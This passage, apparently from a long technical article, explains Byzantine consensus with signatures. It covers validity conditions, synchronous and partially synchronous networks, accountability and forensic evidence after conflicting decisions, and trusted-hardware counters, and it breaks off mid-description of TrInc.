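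The limit for honest-input validity depends on the number of possible values, m. Decentralized Thoughts' *What about Validity* (2022) presents Neiger's 1994 proof that, without signatures, the problem is unsolvable if n ≤ 3t or n ≤ mt. Signatures remove the first restriction, the one-third bound, but they can't remove the second, because its proof again involves no forgery.

Suppose nine parties choose among three routes, and three of the parties may be traitors. Each route gets three votes, and everyone follows the protocol. Whichever route the parties output, its three supporters may be the traitors, in which case no honest party voted for it. With only two traitors, some route always has at least three votes, and at least one of those comes from an honest party. With nine or more possible routes, nine parties can't tolerate even one traitor, because they might all vote for different routes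 and the output could be the traitor's.

### When honest inputs differ

Strong validity restricts the output only if all honest parties have the same input. With two possible values, this is enough to guarantee that the output is some honest party's input, because if the honest inputs differ, each value is the input of at least one honest party. With three or more values, if the honest inputs differ, the output can be a value that only a traitor proposed.

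Constantinescu and colleagues give the example of parties that must agree on the temperature of a room. Honest thermometers differ slightly, so strong validity rarely applies. Suppose four of seven parties are honest and read 20.1, 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4 degrees, while three traitors all report 90. If the parties take the most common value, they output 90. This rule satisfies strong validity, because four identical honest readings would outnumber three false ones. A correct consensus protocol with an honest majority can therefore still output a temperature that no honest party measured.

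At least two approaches exclude such outputs without tolerating fewer faults. One is to require that the output be an honest party's input, but allow a special default output when the honest inputs differ. According to Decentralized Thoughts, this requirement has no stricter limits than ordinary consensus. The parties output a value only if at least t + 1 of them reported it, which ensures that at least one report came from an honest party. In the temperature example, no value has four reports, so the parties output the default and know that they have no common reading.

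For numbers, a protocol can instead require an output within the range of the honest inputs, a condition called convex validity. The median of the common list meets this condition as long as t < n/2, because at least t + 1 readings are at or below the median and at least t + 1 are at or above it, so there is an honest reading on each side. The median of the seven readings is 20.4, but a fourth traitor could move it to 90.

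### Weakening the validity condition

The impossibility proof needs strong validity, so one response to the limit is to require only a weaker validity condition. Weak consensus can be reached with any number of faulty parties. Each party broadcasts its input using a signed-message protocol, outputs v if all n broadcast values are v, and otherwise outputs a default. The honest parties all choose the same output because the broadcasts give them the same n values.

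Under weak validity, a single faulty party is enough to remove any requirement on which value the others output. Suppose the default is "safe", and 99 of a hundred parties are honest and found the bridge unsafe. If the one traitor reports "safe", the group outputs "safe", which weak validity permits. A party that crashes and broadcasts nothing has the same effect. Tolerating any t < n faulty parties also depends on messages arriving on time. Constantinescu and colleagues prove that the bound falls to t < n/2 if the same protocol must also work when nobody is faulty but message delivery has no time limit.

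The parties can do better with the same broadcasts by taking the majority value. They then agree however many of them are faulty, and strong validity also holds when the faulty parties are a minority. In the bridge example with five parties, the honest parties all output "unsafe" regardless of the number of traitors, and this output is acceptable if there are at most two. With three traitors, the honest parties still act together, but the report they act on may be false.

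So a group with a faulty majority loses validity before it loses consistency. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the group needs the output for. If the members only need to act together, for example by choosing one of several equally good meeting times, consistency is most of what they want. But if faulty inspectors can make two honest ones declare a dangerous bridge safe, it helps little that the honest two agree. The honest inspectors also can't tell from the list whether the majority is lying, because a three-to-two split looks the same whichever side is lying.

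### Outputs that anyone can check

Another response is to replace the requirement about honest inputs with a test of the output itself, usually called external validity. In *Quick Order Fairness* (2021), it means the output must satisfy a predicate, a yes-or-no test that every party knows and can compute efficiently. A common example is whether the owner of the money has signed the payment.

External validity suits blockchains better than strong validity. Civit and colleagues point out that honest validators rarely propose identical blocks of transactions, so strong validity would seldom restrict the output. The validators could then accept a faulty validator's block, even one with incorrectly signed transactions. Under external validity, they can accept only a block that passes a validity test.

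*Make Every Word Count* (Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman, 2022) states that strong validity requires n ≥ 2t + 1, while external validity requires only n > t. The paper assumes that all honest parties start with valid inputs. The parties can then broadcast their inputs and choose the first valid one on the resulting list. The list always contains a valid input because at least one party is honest, and no honest party will accept an invalid value.

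If everyone already knows a value that passes the test, the problem is trivial, because they can all output that value. Signatures usually prevent this. The parties can't output a payment before its owner has signed it, because they can't forge the owner's signature. Civit and colleagues note that their definitions don't capture this, because their framework counts any fixed valid payment as an acceptable output in every configuration, even if nobody has seen it yet.

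External validity suits the choice between conflicting payments. Suppose someone signs two payments that spend the same coin, one to Alice and one to Bob. Both signatures are genuine, and either payment would be acceptable alone. The parties only need to agree on the same one, and signed broadcast lets them do that no matter how many are faulty.

If agreement only requires the output to be valid, the honest parties have no guaranteed say in which valid value wins. *Quick Order Fairness* notes that the output need not come from a correct party. If the parties take the first valid entry on the list and party 1 is a traitor, party 1 can choose the output from all the valid values it knows. It could favour its own payment every time and leave out someone else's. *Probabilistic Indistinguishability* describes an additional requirement that limits the probability of choosing a faulty party's value.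 But if three of five parties are traitors, even a uniformly random choice among the five entries picks a traitor's value 60% of the time.

Every party must also be able to carry out the test itself, as it can with a signature on a payment or the solution to an equation. If the claim is that a bridge is safe, the parties can check only that an inspector signed a statement saying so.

Counting signatures might make such statements checkable. Cohen and colleagues suggest a test that accepts a value only if at least t + 1 parties have signed that it was their input, so t traitors can't make a value pass on their own. With five parties and two traitors, a value needs three signatures, which the three honest parties can supply if they agree.

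With three traitors, a value needs four signatures to guarantee that at least one is honest, but there may be only two honest parties. Even if they agree on a value, it can't get four signatures unless traitors also sign it. If the threshold is lowered to two, the honest parties can reach it alone, but so can any two traitors. A useful threshold must be more than t, so that the traitors can't reach it alone, and at most n − t, so that the honest parties can. Such a threshold exists only if n > 2t.

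### Observers meet a limit of one half too

In a 51% attack, an attacker with more than half of the power over a blockchain can change its record. The strong validity argument doesn't explain this limit, because blockchains use external validity, which signed broadcast can provide for any t < n. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* attributes the limit to clients, its term for people who rely on the result without running the protocol, such as merchants waiting for payment.

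Suppose a blockchain has ten validators, five of them faulty, and its clients only listen to the validators. If the protocol has to keep working when five validators fail, the other five must be able to convince a client that a payment has gone through. The five faulty validators can therefore run the protocol among themselves twice, signing with their own keys, once with a payment to Alice and once with a payment of the same money to Bob. They show the first run to Alice and the second to Bob. Each sees what five honest validators would have produced if the other five had failed, so each accepts the payment.

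For clients who only listen, the paper proves a trade-off between safety and liveness. Safety means clients never accept conflicting records, and liveness means new transactions enter the record within a fixed time. The share of faulty validators a protocol can tolerate while staying safe, plus the share it can tolerate while staying live, must be less than one. For example, if clients accept a block only when 80 of 100 validators have signed it, a suitable protocol can stay safe with up to 79 faulty validators but live with only up to 20. A protocol can therefore guarantee both properties against the same number of faults only if fewer than half of the validators are faulty.

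Alice and Bob could expose the attack by showing each other what they had received, just as the lieutenants exposed a commander who signed two orders. If all clients relay messages and follow the protocol continuously from the start, they can have both safety and liveness with 99% of the validators faulty. Clients who relay messages but are sometimes offline have to trade safety against liveness. One protocol in the paper gives them safety with up to 99% of validators faulty but liveness only up to 49%, and another does the reverse.

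## Why the guarantee also depends on timing

Signed broadcast can tolerate any number of traitors, and signed consensus can tolerate any minority of them, only if every message between honest parties arrives by a known deadline. Without that deadline, signed consensus needs more than two thirds of the parties to be honest, just as unsigned consensus does.

### Networks without a reliable deadline

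In a synchronous network, parties can rely on every message arriving within a time limit, usually written Δ. In an asynchronous network, every message arrives eventually but there is no time limit, so a party that is still waiting can't tell whether a message is late or was never sent. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus in such a network if even one party may crash. Randomised protocols can, as long as t < n/3. The one in *Optimal Adaptive Multi-Valued Byzantine Agreement* takes an expected number of rounds that doesn't grow with the number of parties.

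Most real networks lie somewhere in between. In 1988, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, gave two definitions of a partially synchronous network:

- A limit Δ exists, but the parties don't know what it is.
- The parties know Δ, but it holds only from some moment on, and they don't know when that moment comes.

The second definition suits a network that normally delivers messages on time but has outages. Honest parties must never reach conflicting decisions, however long an outage lasts, but they may wait until it ends to decide. The delay limit then has to hold only long enough for them to finish.

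Dwork and colleagues considered the simpler approach of setting a limit on message delay and counting a party as faulty whenever one of its messages takes longer. They rejected it because, if the limit is too short, every party may soon count as faulty, and the protocol then guarantees nothing.

### A third of the parties can split the rest

Suppose a signed protocol for a partially synchronous network tolerates t traitors among n parties, with 3 ≤ n ≤ 3t. Divide the parties into groups A, B and C of at most t each, and compare three runs:

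| Run | Group A | Group B | Group C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | honest, input 1 | honest, input 1 | crashed | A outputs 1 |
| 2 | crashed | honest, input 0 | honest, input 0 | C outputs 0 |
| 3 | honest, input 1 | faulty | honest, input 0 | A outputs 1 and C outputs 0 |

In run 1, C may never answer, so A and B must eventually decide without it. All honest inputs are 1, so they output 1. Even weak validity, which restricts the output only when nobody is faulty, forces this result, because A and B can't rule out that C is honest, also has input 1, and is merely slow. Run 2 is the same with the roles of A and C exchanged.

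In run 3, messages between A and C take longer than either group needs to decide. Both definitions of partial synchrony allow this. B behaves towards A as it did in run 1 and towards C as it did in run 2. A therefore sees what it saw in run 1 and outputs 1, while C outputs 0.

B signs conflicting messages for A and C with its own keys, so it never has to forge anything. The proof of the one-third bound for unsigned messages needed a traitor who could imitate an honest party. Here B doesn't need to imitate anyone, because the delay keeps A from hearing anything from C that could contradict B. Decentralized Thoughts notes that a shared key list doesn't help, and that the proof needs both the delay and B's conflicting messages. If faulty parties can only crash, partially synchronous protocols can tolerate any minority of them. Trusted hardware that stops B from signing conflicting messages would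 also block run 3.

Whether delay breaks the guarantee also depends on which links it affects. *Granular Synchrony* (2024) studies networks in which some links deliver messages on time and others may not. When the links are a mix of synchronous and partially synchronous, consensus despite t crashes is possible if and only if every group of n − t parties can together reach at least t + 1 parties on time.

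### Proof that arrives too late

A and C will eventually have proof that B lied. Suppose each group would decide after one minute if the other stayed silent, and messages between them take two minutes. A forwards B's signed messages to C. After two minutes, C can compare them with its own and see that B signed contradictory statements, but C decided a minute earlier and may already have acted on the decision.

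C can't solve this by waiting longer. If A has crashed, C would wait forever. A time limit doesn't help either, because a message can take longer than any limit the protocol sets. In a synchronous network, C knows after the last round that any warning from an honest party would have reached it.

A group of 3t + 1 parties can avoid the problem by requiring more signatures before deciding. With four parties and one traitor, for example, each party waits until three have signed for a value. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so they share at least one honest party, which won't sign for conflicting values. With three parties and one traitor, a party can count on only two signatures, and two different pairs may share only the traitor. In a synchronous network, signatures from t + 1 parties are often enough because, as Decentralized Thoughts explains, a single honest party can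 inform all the others.

The three runs also show that broadcast fails, if the sender is in group B and has the value 1 in the first run and 0 in the second. Broadcast as defined earlier fails even if at most one party can be faulty. If the sender crashes before sending anything, the others must eventually output some default. If the sender is honest but all its messages are slow, the others see the same silence and output the same default, although validity requires them to output the sender's value.

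### One protocol for both kinds of network

A group may expect its network to be punctual without being sure of it. Blum, Katz and Loss, in *Synchronous Consensus with Optimal Asynchronous Fallback Guarantees* (2019), asked what a single protocol can achieve if the parties don't know which kind of network they are in. It should tolerate ts faults if the network is synchronous and ta faults if it is asynchronous. They proved that consensus with strong validity is possible exactly when ta < n/3 and

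n > 2ts + ta.

A hundred parties can therefore tolerate 49 traitors if the network delivers messages on time and one if it is slow. They could instead choose to tolerate 40 and 19 respectively, or 33 in both cases.

The protocol has two stages. In the first, each party broadcasts its input with a version of the Dolev–Strong protocol. A party that obtains at least 2ta + 1 values takes the majority value, and otherwise it keeps its own input. In the second stage, the parties run an asynchronous consensus protocol on the results. This second protocol is fully secure against ta traitors and preserves a unanimous honest input against as many as ts.

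When messages arrive on time, the first stage gives all honest parties the same value, and the second stage preserves it. When messages are late, the first stage may leave honest parties with different values, but if they all started with the same value, they still hold it afterward. Since nobody can forge an honest sender's signature, a late broadcast from an honest party produces either the right value or none. At most ta of the 2ta + 1 values are then wrong, so the majority is right. The second stage then brings the honest parties to agreement.

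The condition is necessary for the same reason as the one-third bound. Let groups A and C have ts members each and group B have ta. In the first two runs, the network is synchronous and one of the large groups, A or C, has crashed. In the third, the network is asynchronous and only the small group B is faulty. If ts and ta are equal, the condition becomes n > 3t.

### Surviving delays when nobody is faulty

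Constantinescu and colleagues proved in 2025 that n > 2ts + ta is necessary for every validity condition except the trivial ones, which a fixed output always satisfies, so weakening the requirement on the output doesn't help. The result is most surprising when ta = 0, because n must still exceed 2ts even though the protocol has to work on a slow network only if every party is honest.

On a synchronous network with signatures, weak consensus tolerates any number of faults. Requiring it to also survive delays when nobody is faulty is a modest extra demand, but it reduces the number of faults it can tolerate. Suppose ten parties, split into two halves, want to meet this requirement and also tolerate five faults when the network is synchronous.

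1. The first half all have input 0, and the second half have crashed. The first half must output something. They can't tell this from a slow network on which all ten parties are honest and have input 0, where weak validity requires 0. So they output 0.
2. By the same reasoning, if the second half all have input 1 and the first half have crashed, the second half output 1.
3. All ten parties are honest, the first half have input 0 and the second half have input 1. Messages within each half are prompt, but messages between the halves are slow. Each half sees what it saw when the other had crashed, so the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

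The limit drops to ts < n/2 because nobody lies or signs conflicting messages in the third case, so there is no misbehavior to detect with signatures.

This argument does not apply to purely synchronous protocols, but only because they guarantee nothing when messages are late. Suppose ten honest parties, all with input 1, run weak consensus by signed broadcast with a default of 0. If every message to one party is late, that party outputs 0 while the other nine output 1.

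To cover every nontrivial validity condition, Constantinescu and colleagues start from a run in which the two halves receive no messages from each other, then let one more message arrive on time in each successive run. The sender of that message can't detect the change, so its output stays the same, and the other half has to agree with it. In the last run, every message arrives on time and the output is still the same, so the output can't depend on the inputs.

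### Choosing the round length

Operators of a synchronous protocol have to choose Δ from measurements, and delays on real networks are usually short but occasionally very long. In *Message Size Matters*, Milošević, Cason and colleagues (2025) measured delays on commercial cloud services over three months. Of the 2-kilobyte messages sent between five distant Amazon data centres, 99.99% arrived within 197.5 milliseconds, but the slowest took 2,008.5 milliseconds, about ten times as long.

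They report two ways designers have set Δ. One system for wide-area networks uses the 99.99th percentile of delay, and another, on a local network, uses 50 times the longest delay observed. The table applies both rules to the delays between data centres and also includes the longest delay itself. The times are for one Dolev–Strong broadcast and exclude computation and clock differences.

| Rule for the round length | Length of a round | 10 parties, 8 traitors (9 rounds) | 100 parties, 98 traitors (99 rounds) |
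|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99th percentile | 0.2 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Longest delay observed | 2 seconds | 18 seconds | 3.3 minutes |
| 50 times the longest delay | 100 seconds | 15 minutes | 2.8 hours |

With the shortest rounds, one message in 10,000 is late, and a single late message can break agreement. Suppose that eight of ten parties are traitors, including the sender, and that the two honest parties, P and Q, have both accepted "attack". In round 8, the traitors send P the order "retreat" with all eight of their signatures. P accepts it, adds its own signature and sends it to Q for round 9, the last round. If this message is late, Q rejects it and outputs "attack", while P, which has accepted two orders, outputs the default.

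The traitors can set up every broadcast they send this way and wait for the network to fail. If they send one broadcast after another at 1.8 seconds each, and late messages occur at random, the honest parties will disagree about once every five hours. An attacker who can slow the link between P and Q can cause the disagreement without waiting for a random delay.

A late message does less harm when more parties are honest, because the same information travels by several routes. If an honest sender's message to Q is late, Q can still get the value from another honest party in round 2. Milošević, Cason and colleagues (2024) found that some synchronous protocols stay correct even if some messages miss the deadline. With only two honest parties, there may be no second route, so a group that relies on very high fault tolerance should choose Δ most cautiously.

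Large messages need even longer rounds. Between the same data centres, the 99.99th percentile delay for 128-kilobyte messages was 1.4 seconds and the longest was 7.3 seconds. Milošević and colleagues therefore designed AlterBFT, a consensus protocol for an honest majority in which only messages of up to 4 kilobytes have to arrive on time. The leader sends a large block of transactions together with a small signed vote, which contains only a short fingerprint of the block. Two votes for different fingerprints prove equivocation, even if the blocks have not arrived yet. In their tests, AlterBFT reached decisions 1.5 to 14.9 times faster than existing synchronous protocols.

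*Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) instead uses two limits on message delay, a short one for normal operation under partial synchrony and a much longer one only for recovery after an attack has made honest parties disagree. If messages exceed even the longer limit, the usual guarantees of partial synchrony still hold. Without any such limit, no protocol can guarantee recovery that undoes only a bounded part of the record.

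### Results that nobody can check afterwards

Timing still matters after a Dolev–Strong broadcast is over, because a signature chain doesn't show when it arrived. Someone who was offline during the broadcast therefore can't tell from the chain whether it arrived on time.

Consider a sender and three lieutenants, two of whom may be traitors in total, with "retreat" as the default. The next day, an auditor asks what the result was. The sender and Lieutenant 1 present a signed order to attack and say that it went out in round 1. Lieutenants 2 and 3 say that they received nothing and retreated. There are two possibilities:

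- The sender and Lieutenant 1 are honest, the order went out on time, and the correct result was "attack". Lieutenants 2 and 3 are lying.
- The sender and Lieutenant 1 are traitors who kept the order to themselves until the protocol was over. Lieutenants 2 and 3 are honest, and the correct result was "retreat".

The auditor receives the same signatures and statements in both cases. Adding a signed timestamp to each message doesn't help, because traitors can sign false timestamps. Decentralized Thoughts points out that a server can show a client when it received a message only if it signs and forwards the message immediately and the client is online to check it in the next round.

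With an honest majority, the auditor can ask every party and accept the answer that at least t + 1 of them give, because all honest parties give the same answer. When half or more of the parties may be traitors, the traitors can give as many matching answers as the honest parties.

This matters for a replicated service, in which several servers keep copies of the same records so the service survives if some fail. Its clients usually connect when they need something and then leave. *Consensus Under Adversary Majority Done Right* proves that such clients can't have both safety and liveness if half the servers may be faulty, even with help from clients who stayed online. Clients have no registered keys, so an attacker can invent any number of them to vouch for a false record.

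Clients can preserve at least safety by using the paper's "freezing" protocol. A client that receives a record certified by the servers first forwards it to the other clients and waits for Δ. It accepts the record only if no conflicting certified record arrives. If one does, the client stops accepting new entries that conflict with it, so a faulty majority can halt the service but can't make two clients accept different histories. The client software of Tendermint, a widely used blockchain protocol, already stops when it sees a conflict, but by then it may have accepted one of the two records. Waiting for Δ before accepting a record would prevent this.

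The waiting period works only if messages between clients arrive on time. Servers can combine it with a partially synchronous protocol that tolerates faults in fewer than a third of the servers. Clients then accept conflicting records only if messages are late and at least a third of the servers are faulty at the same time.

### Buterin's proposal for 99% fault tolerance

Buterin's 2018 post, *A Guide to 99% Fault Tolerant Consensus*, combines two protocols in a similar way, but gives the stronger guarantee only to observers who are online throughout. An ordinary consensus protocol runs continuously and adds blocks to a chain. It tolerates faults in up to a third or a half of its participants, depending on the protocol, and people can check its results later. Every 4,096 seconds, 512 randomly chosen participants also run a signed broadcast protocol to settle which version of the chain counts.

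The participants propose chains that the ordinary protocol has already finalised. They discard any that are invalid or that don't continue the chain chosen last time. If two conflicting chains remain, they choose the one whose hash, a number computed from its contents, is lower. Online observers follow the same rules but use the earlier deadlines, which give them time to warn the participants.

Each protocol keeps observers on one chain when the other fails. If traitors take over the ordinary protocol and finalise two conflicting chains, the signed broadcasts still lead all online observers to the same one, provided that at least one of the 512 participants is honest and that network delay and clock differences add up to less than four seconds. If the network is slower than that but the ordinary protocol is within its fault limit, observers may accept different blocks, but these all belong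 to the same chain, with some observers further along it than others.

The combination can fail if both assumptions break at the same time or in consecutive rounds. Suppose late messages leave some observers at block X and others at the next block, Y. Traitors then get the ordinary protocol to finalise a block W that follows X but not Y. The first observers accept W, while the others reject it because it doesn't continue their chain.

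Buterin puts the tolerance of this design at about 95%, and more participants and longer runs would bring it closer to 100%. But an observer gets this guarantee only by watching the whole run, which takes more than an hour. A merchant who connects once a day to check for payments has only the ordinary protocol's guarantee, and can't rely on the record if half the participants are faulty.

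## Signatures as evidence when the fault limit is exceeded

If more parties are faulty than a protocol can tolerate, honest parties may reach conflicting decisions. Signatures may show who caused the conflict, though they can't undo it. A protocol is accountable if, whenever two honest parties decide differently, the honest parties obtain proof against some minimum number of faulty parties and never against an honest one. *As easy as ABC* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) defines proof against a party as a set of messages signed by that party that it could not have sent while following the protocol. The simplest example is the two conflicting orders signed by a treacherous commander.

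### Counting the shared signers

Suppose four parties, A, B, C and D, use a protocol that tolerates one traitor. A party decides on a value once it holds signatures for that value from three parties, and each party may sign for only one value. A decides on "attack" with signatures from A, C and D, while B decides on "retreat" with signatures from B, C and D. The two decisions require six signatures from only four parties, so at least two parties must have signed for both values. Honest parties sign for only one, so C and D are traitors.

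If a decision needs n − t signatures, two conflicting decisions share at least 2(n − t) − n = n − 2t signers, which is t + 1 when n = 3t + 1. A group of 100 that tolerates 33 traitors can therefore identify at least 34 traitors after a conflict.

With at most t traitors, at least one shared signer would be honest, so the conflict can't happen. If it does happen, every shared signer is guilty. This reasoning doesn't require an honest majority. Lewis-Pye, Neu and colleagues note in *Accountable Liveness* (2025) that suitable protocols produce proof of guilt even if all but two parties are faulty. But when n = 3t + 1, no protocol can guarantee identifying more than t + 1 traitors, because that many can cause the conflict while any others stay silent.

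The ABC method adds this kind of evidence to any consensus protocol. After running the protocol, each party signs a confirmation of its result, sends it to everyone, and waits for n − t matching confirmations before deciding. The traitors can make honest parties decide differently only by signing conflicting confirmations, no matter how they manipulated the original protocol. Parties that notice a conflict share the confirmations they hold, so every honest party obtains the proof.

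The counting also works with other numbers of signatures. In *BlueBottle* (2025), a blockchain protocol, six validators can tolerate one traitor. One kind of conflict requires five votes for one block and three for another, so at least two validators must have voted for both.

### Protocols that leave no evidence

Without an added confirmation round, the evidence depends on protocol details that don't matter in normal operation. In *BFT Protocol Forensics*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined several protocols that run in numbered attempts, called views, each with its own leader. The counting argument applies directly if both decisions fall in the same view, but if they fall in different views, a party's signatures for two values may be legitimate, because the rules sometimes let it change its vote.

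In PBFT, a widely studied protocol for partially synchronous networks, signed messages can be used to find the culprits in that case. A party that has seen 2t + 1 parties support a value "locks" on it. A later leader can propose a different value only by showing signed reports from 2t + 1 parties about their locks. To overturn a decision, traitors must therefore sign in support of the first value and later sign a report that hides their lock on it. The culprits are the parties that are both supporters and reporters, and there are at least t + 1 of them.

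The table gives the results for 3t + 1 parties. The positive results hold for up to 2t traitors. The evidence has to convince an outsider who collects the parties' records.

| Protocol | Evidence after conflicting decisions |
|---|---|
| PBFT with all messages signed | t + 1 culprits, using one honest party's records |
| HotStuff, if each vote states the view of the earlier votes it relies on | t + 1 culprits, using one honest party's records |
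| HotStuff, if each vote contains only a hash of those earlier votes | t + 1 culprits, using t + 1 honest parties' records |
| HotStuff, if votes contain neither | at most one culprit |
| PBFT with shared-key tags on some messages | none |
| Algorand | none |

Shared-key tags can't prove to outsiders who sent a message, because the receiver could have made them. In the HotStuff version without links to earlier votes, a traitor can pretend it had a good reason to change its vote. Algorand lets parties act when expected messages don't arrive, so traitors can break agreement by claiming they received nothing.

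*Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* (Civit, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this "forensic support", in which someone may have to assemble evidence from several parties, from accountability, in which every honest party obtains the proof. Its ABC++ method provides both with fewer messages than ABC. Only a randomly chosen committee signs confirmations, so the number of messages grows more slowly than n², but the proof identifies only about a third of the committee rather than a third of the whole group.

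### More tolerance means less evidence

Signed consensus in a synchronous network can tolerate any faulty minority, but it leaves little evidence when that limit is exceeded. Sheng and colleagues prove that with n = 2t + 1 parties, no protocol can guarantee proof that more than one party misbehaved.

Suppose five parties use a protocol that tolerates two traitors, and parties 3, 4 and 5 are all faulty. Parties 1 and 2 hear only from party 5. They must still decide, because as far as they can tell, parties 3 and 4 may have crashed. Party 5 also runs the protocol with parties 3 and 4, and that run reaches a different decision. Parties 1 and 2 later tell an investigator that they heard nothing from parties 3 and 4, and parties 3 and 4 say the same about parties 1 and 2. Only party 5 signed messages in both runs.

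No protocol that must keep working when t parties fail can guarantee outsiders more names than the number of shared signers, n − 2t. *Short Paper* (Neu, Tas and Tse, 2023) derives this limit from the effects of delay. With ten parties, a protocol that tolerates three faults can guarantee four names, one that tolerates four can guarantee two, and one that tolerates five can guarantee none.

They also prove that if t traitors, helped by late messages, can make honest parties reach conflicting decisions, the protocol can't guarantee proof against t + 1 culprits. Suppose D is the only traitor among four parties, and delays between A, B and C lead to conflicting decisions. The same records could arise on a prompt network if D and two of the others were traitors who pretended that messages had arrived late, so any of A, B and C could be the only honest party. A proof that names two culprits must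 name at least one of these three, who is honest in one of the possible cases.

Late messages can lead parties in a plain Dolev–Strong broadcast to different results even when all of them are honest, so the protocol can't guarantee evidence against even one culprit. Neu and colleagues add accountability to synchronous protocols by having each party sign at most one result for each position in the record and having outsiders accept only results with 2t + 1 signatures. But a temporary delay can then block the group permanently. If the delay leads two of four parties to sign different results and the one traitor refuses to sign, neither result can get the required three signatures.

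Accountability is also useful for protocols designed to tolerate only crashes, where a single traitor can make honest nodes reach conflicting decisions. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds it to Raft and Paxos, the two most common protocols of this type, so that an audit after a conflict identifies at least one culprit.

### Checking a party's work from its log

A party can also break the rules without signing two obviously conflicting votes. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) gives the example of a server with ten units of storage that lends eight to one client and, before getting them back, lends five to another. Each grant looks ordinary to the client that receives it, and the fault is visible only when the two are compared.

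In PeerReview, each party keeps a log of everything it sends and receives. Each entry includes a hash of the entries before it, so changing an old entry changes all later hashes. When a party sends or acknowledges a message, it signs the latest hash and so commits to the whole log up to that point. Other parties, acting as its witnesses, collect these signed hashes, request the log, and run a correct copy of the party's program on the logged inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault.

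The dishonest server could keep a separate log for each client, but it couldn't produce a single log that matches both signed hashes. PeerReview requires deterministic programs and at least one honest witness for each faulty party. If the system has to catch every detectable fault, the number of messages grows with n².

*Crime and Punishment in Distributed Byzantine Decision Tasks* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues) uses the term "evasion" for a fault in which a party sends a message that doesn't follow from the messages it received. Suppose a party receives signed inputs of 1, 1 and 0, and announces that the majority is 0. Its signature on that result doesn't prove that it misbehaved, because others don't know which inputs it received. If the rules require it to attach the signed inputs, anyone can repeat the calculation. But the party can still leave out an input and claim that it never arrived.

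*Polygraph* (Civit, Gilbert and Gramoli, 2021) applies the idea to a consensus protocol. Parties justify what they send by attaching signed messages from at most the two preceding rounds. After a conflict, honest parties can prove the guilt of at least a third of the group from records they already hold. PeerReview, by contrast, may need a suspect's log, and if the suspect refuses to hand it over, the others can suspect it but not prove its guilt. A blockchain using Polygraph processed more than 10,000 transactions per second on 80 machines across several continents.

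### Faults that leave no proof

A party that withholds a message leaves no signature to use as evidence. *SoK* (2026), a review of the Tendermint blockchain protocol, notes that a vote withheld by a validator looks the same as one lost by the network. Even on a reliable network, if B says that C never sent it a message and C says that it did, outsiders can't tell who is lying.

The parties can sometimes still assign blame by majority. In Lewis-Pye and colleagues' protocol, parties report whose messages they are missing when they see no progress. When the network is prompt, honest parties don't blame each other, so if most parties are honest, no majority blames an honest party. By comparing many periods, the protocol can identify culprits even if the network is sometimes slow. This works only if fewer than half of the parties are faulty and the network is prompt more than half of the time.

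A traitor can avoid majority blame by ignoring only a few parties. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 31 parties in which a traitor can ignore up to ten honest ones without consequences, but a majority accuses it if it ignores an eleventh. Requiring fewer accusations risks blaming honest parties. In the paper's tests with 2% of messages lost, a threshold just above the fault limit led to false accusations against 91.2% of honest parties, compared with 0.002% under the majority rule.

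A majority accusation is also weaker evidence than two conflicting signatures from the same party, because a faulty majority can falsely accuse an honest party but can't forge that party's signature on a conflicting vote.

False reports of private observations leave no proof either. Haeberlen and colleagues mention a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log may show that it followed its program, so exposing the lie takes outside information, such as a satellite image. If three of five bridge inspectors lie, the group may also agree on the wrong answer without anyone signing contradictory statements. Signatures record what each inspector reported, which helps assign blame if someone later checks the bridge.

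### Whether the evidence comes too late

Accountability can't reliably prevent a conflict. The Polygraph paper proves that, once a third of the parties may be faulty, no protocol for partially synchronous networks can guarantee that an honest party has proof against even one culprit before it makes a conflicting decision. Haeberlen and colleagues accept that accountability alone is not enough where a fault does irreversible harm, such as deleting every copy of a file or dispensing cash from a machine. Where the harm can be undone, accountability can deter attacks and help the group recover.

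Deterrence depends on the penalty reaching the attacker. In proof-of-stake blockchains, validators deposit money that they can lose if they break the rules. *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* sets out three requirements for such a penalty:

- There must be proof that identifies at least some of the culprits.
- The honest parties must receive it before the attackers can withdraw their money.
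- The honest parties must then agree on the state of the record after the penalty.

If message delays have no known limit, an attacker with a third of the deposits can split the honest parties and sell its holdings before they find out. If there is a known limit, even one of days or weeks, penalties can work as long as the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits. Withdrawals must take long enough for the evidence to arrive first.

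Removing the culprits also requires agreement, but the original protocol has already failed. The recovery procedure in *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* lets the honest parties agree on a set of provably faulty parties and on the part of the record before the conflict, then restart. Suppose 60 of 100 parties are traitors. The first conflict exposes at least 34, leaving at most 26 traitors among 66 parties. They can cause a second conflict, but it exposes at least 24 more, leaving at most two traitors among 42 parties.

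Some tasks don't need agreement on whom to exclude. In *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (2026), parties combine contributions from many sources. Anyone who sees two conflicting signed entries can build a proof from them and permanently exclude the signer. Other parties exclude the signer when the proof reaches them, without a vote. Any form of exclusion fails if the culprit can return under a new identity.

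Stolen keys are a more serious problem, because they can make the evidence implicate an honest party. The ABC method assumes that nobody else ever learns an honest party's private key. Suppose that only D of the four parties is a traitor, but D has stolen C's key. C honestly signs "attack", and D uses the key to sign "retreat" in C's name. A and B make conflicting decisions as before, and the proof again implicates C and D. But it shows only that both values were signed with C's key, and C can't prove that someone else signed "retreat". The group should stop accepting C's key whether or not C is honest, but taking C's deposit may punish a victim of theft.

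## Trusted hardware that prevents contradictory messages

Trusted hardware can stop a traitor from signing conflicting messages, whereas signatures alone expose the traitor only after it has sent them. Each party's computer, called the host, gets a small device that holds a signing key and never signs two different messages with the same number. The host may be faulty in any way, but the protocol assumes that the device either works correctly or doesn't work at all.

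### A counter that never reuses a number

In the design by Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, the device is little more than a counter and a key. It needs no access to the host's memory, so it could plug into a USB port. The manufacturer gives each device its own private key and a certificate showing that the matching public key belongs to a genuine device. A host sends message 7 as follows:

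1. The host gives the device a hash of the message and requests the number 7.
2. The device compares 7 with its counter. If the counter is already higher, the device rejects the request.
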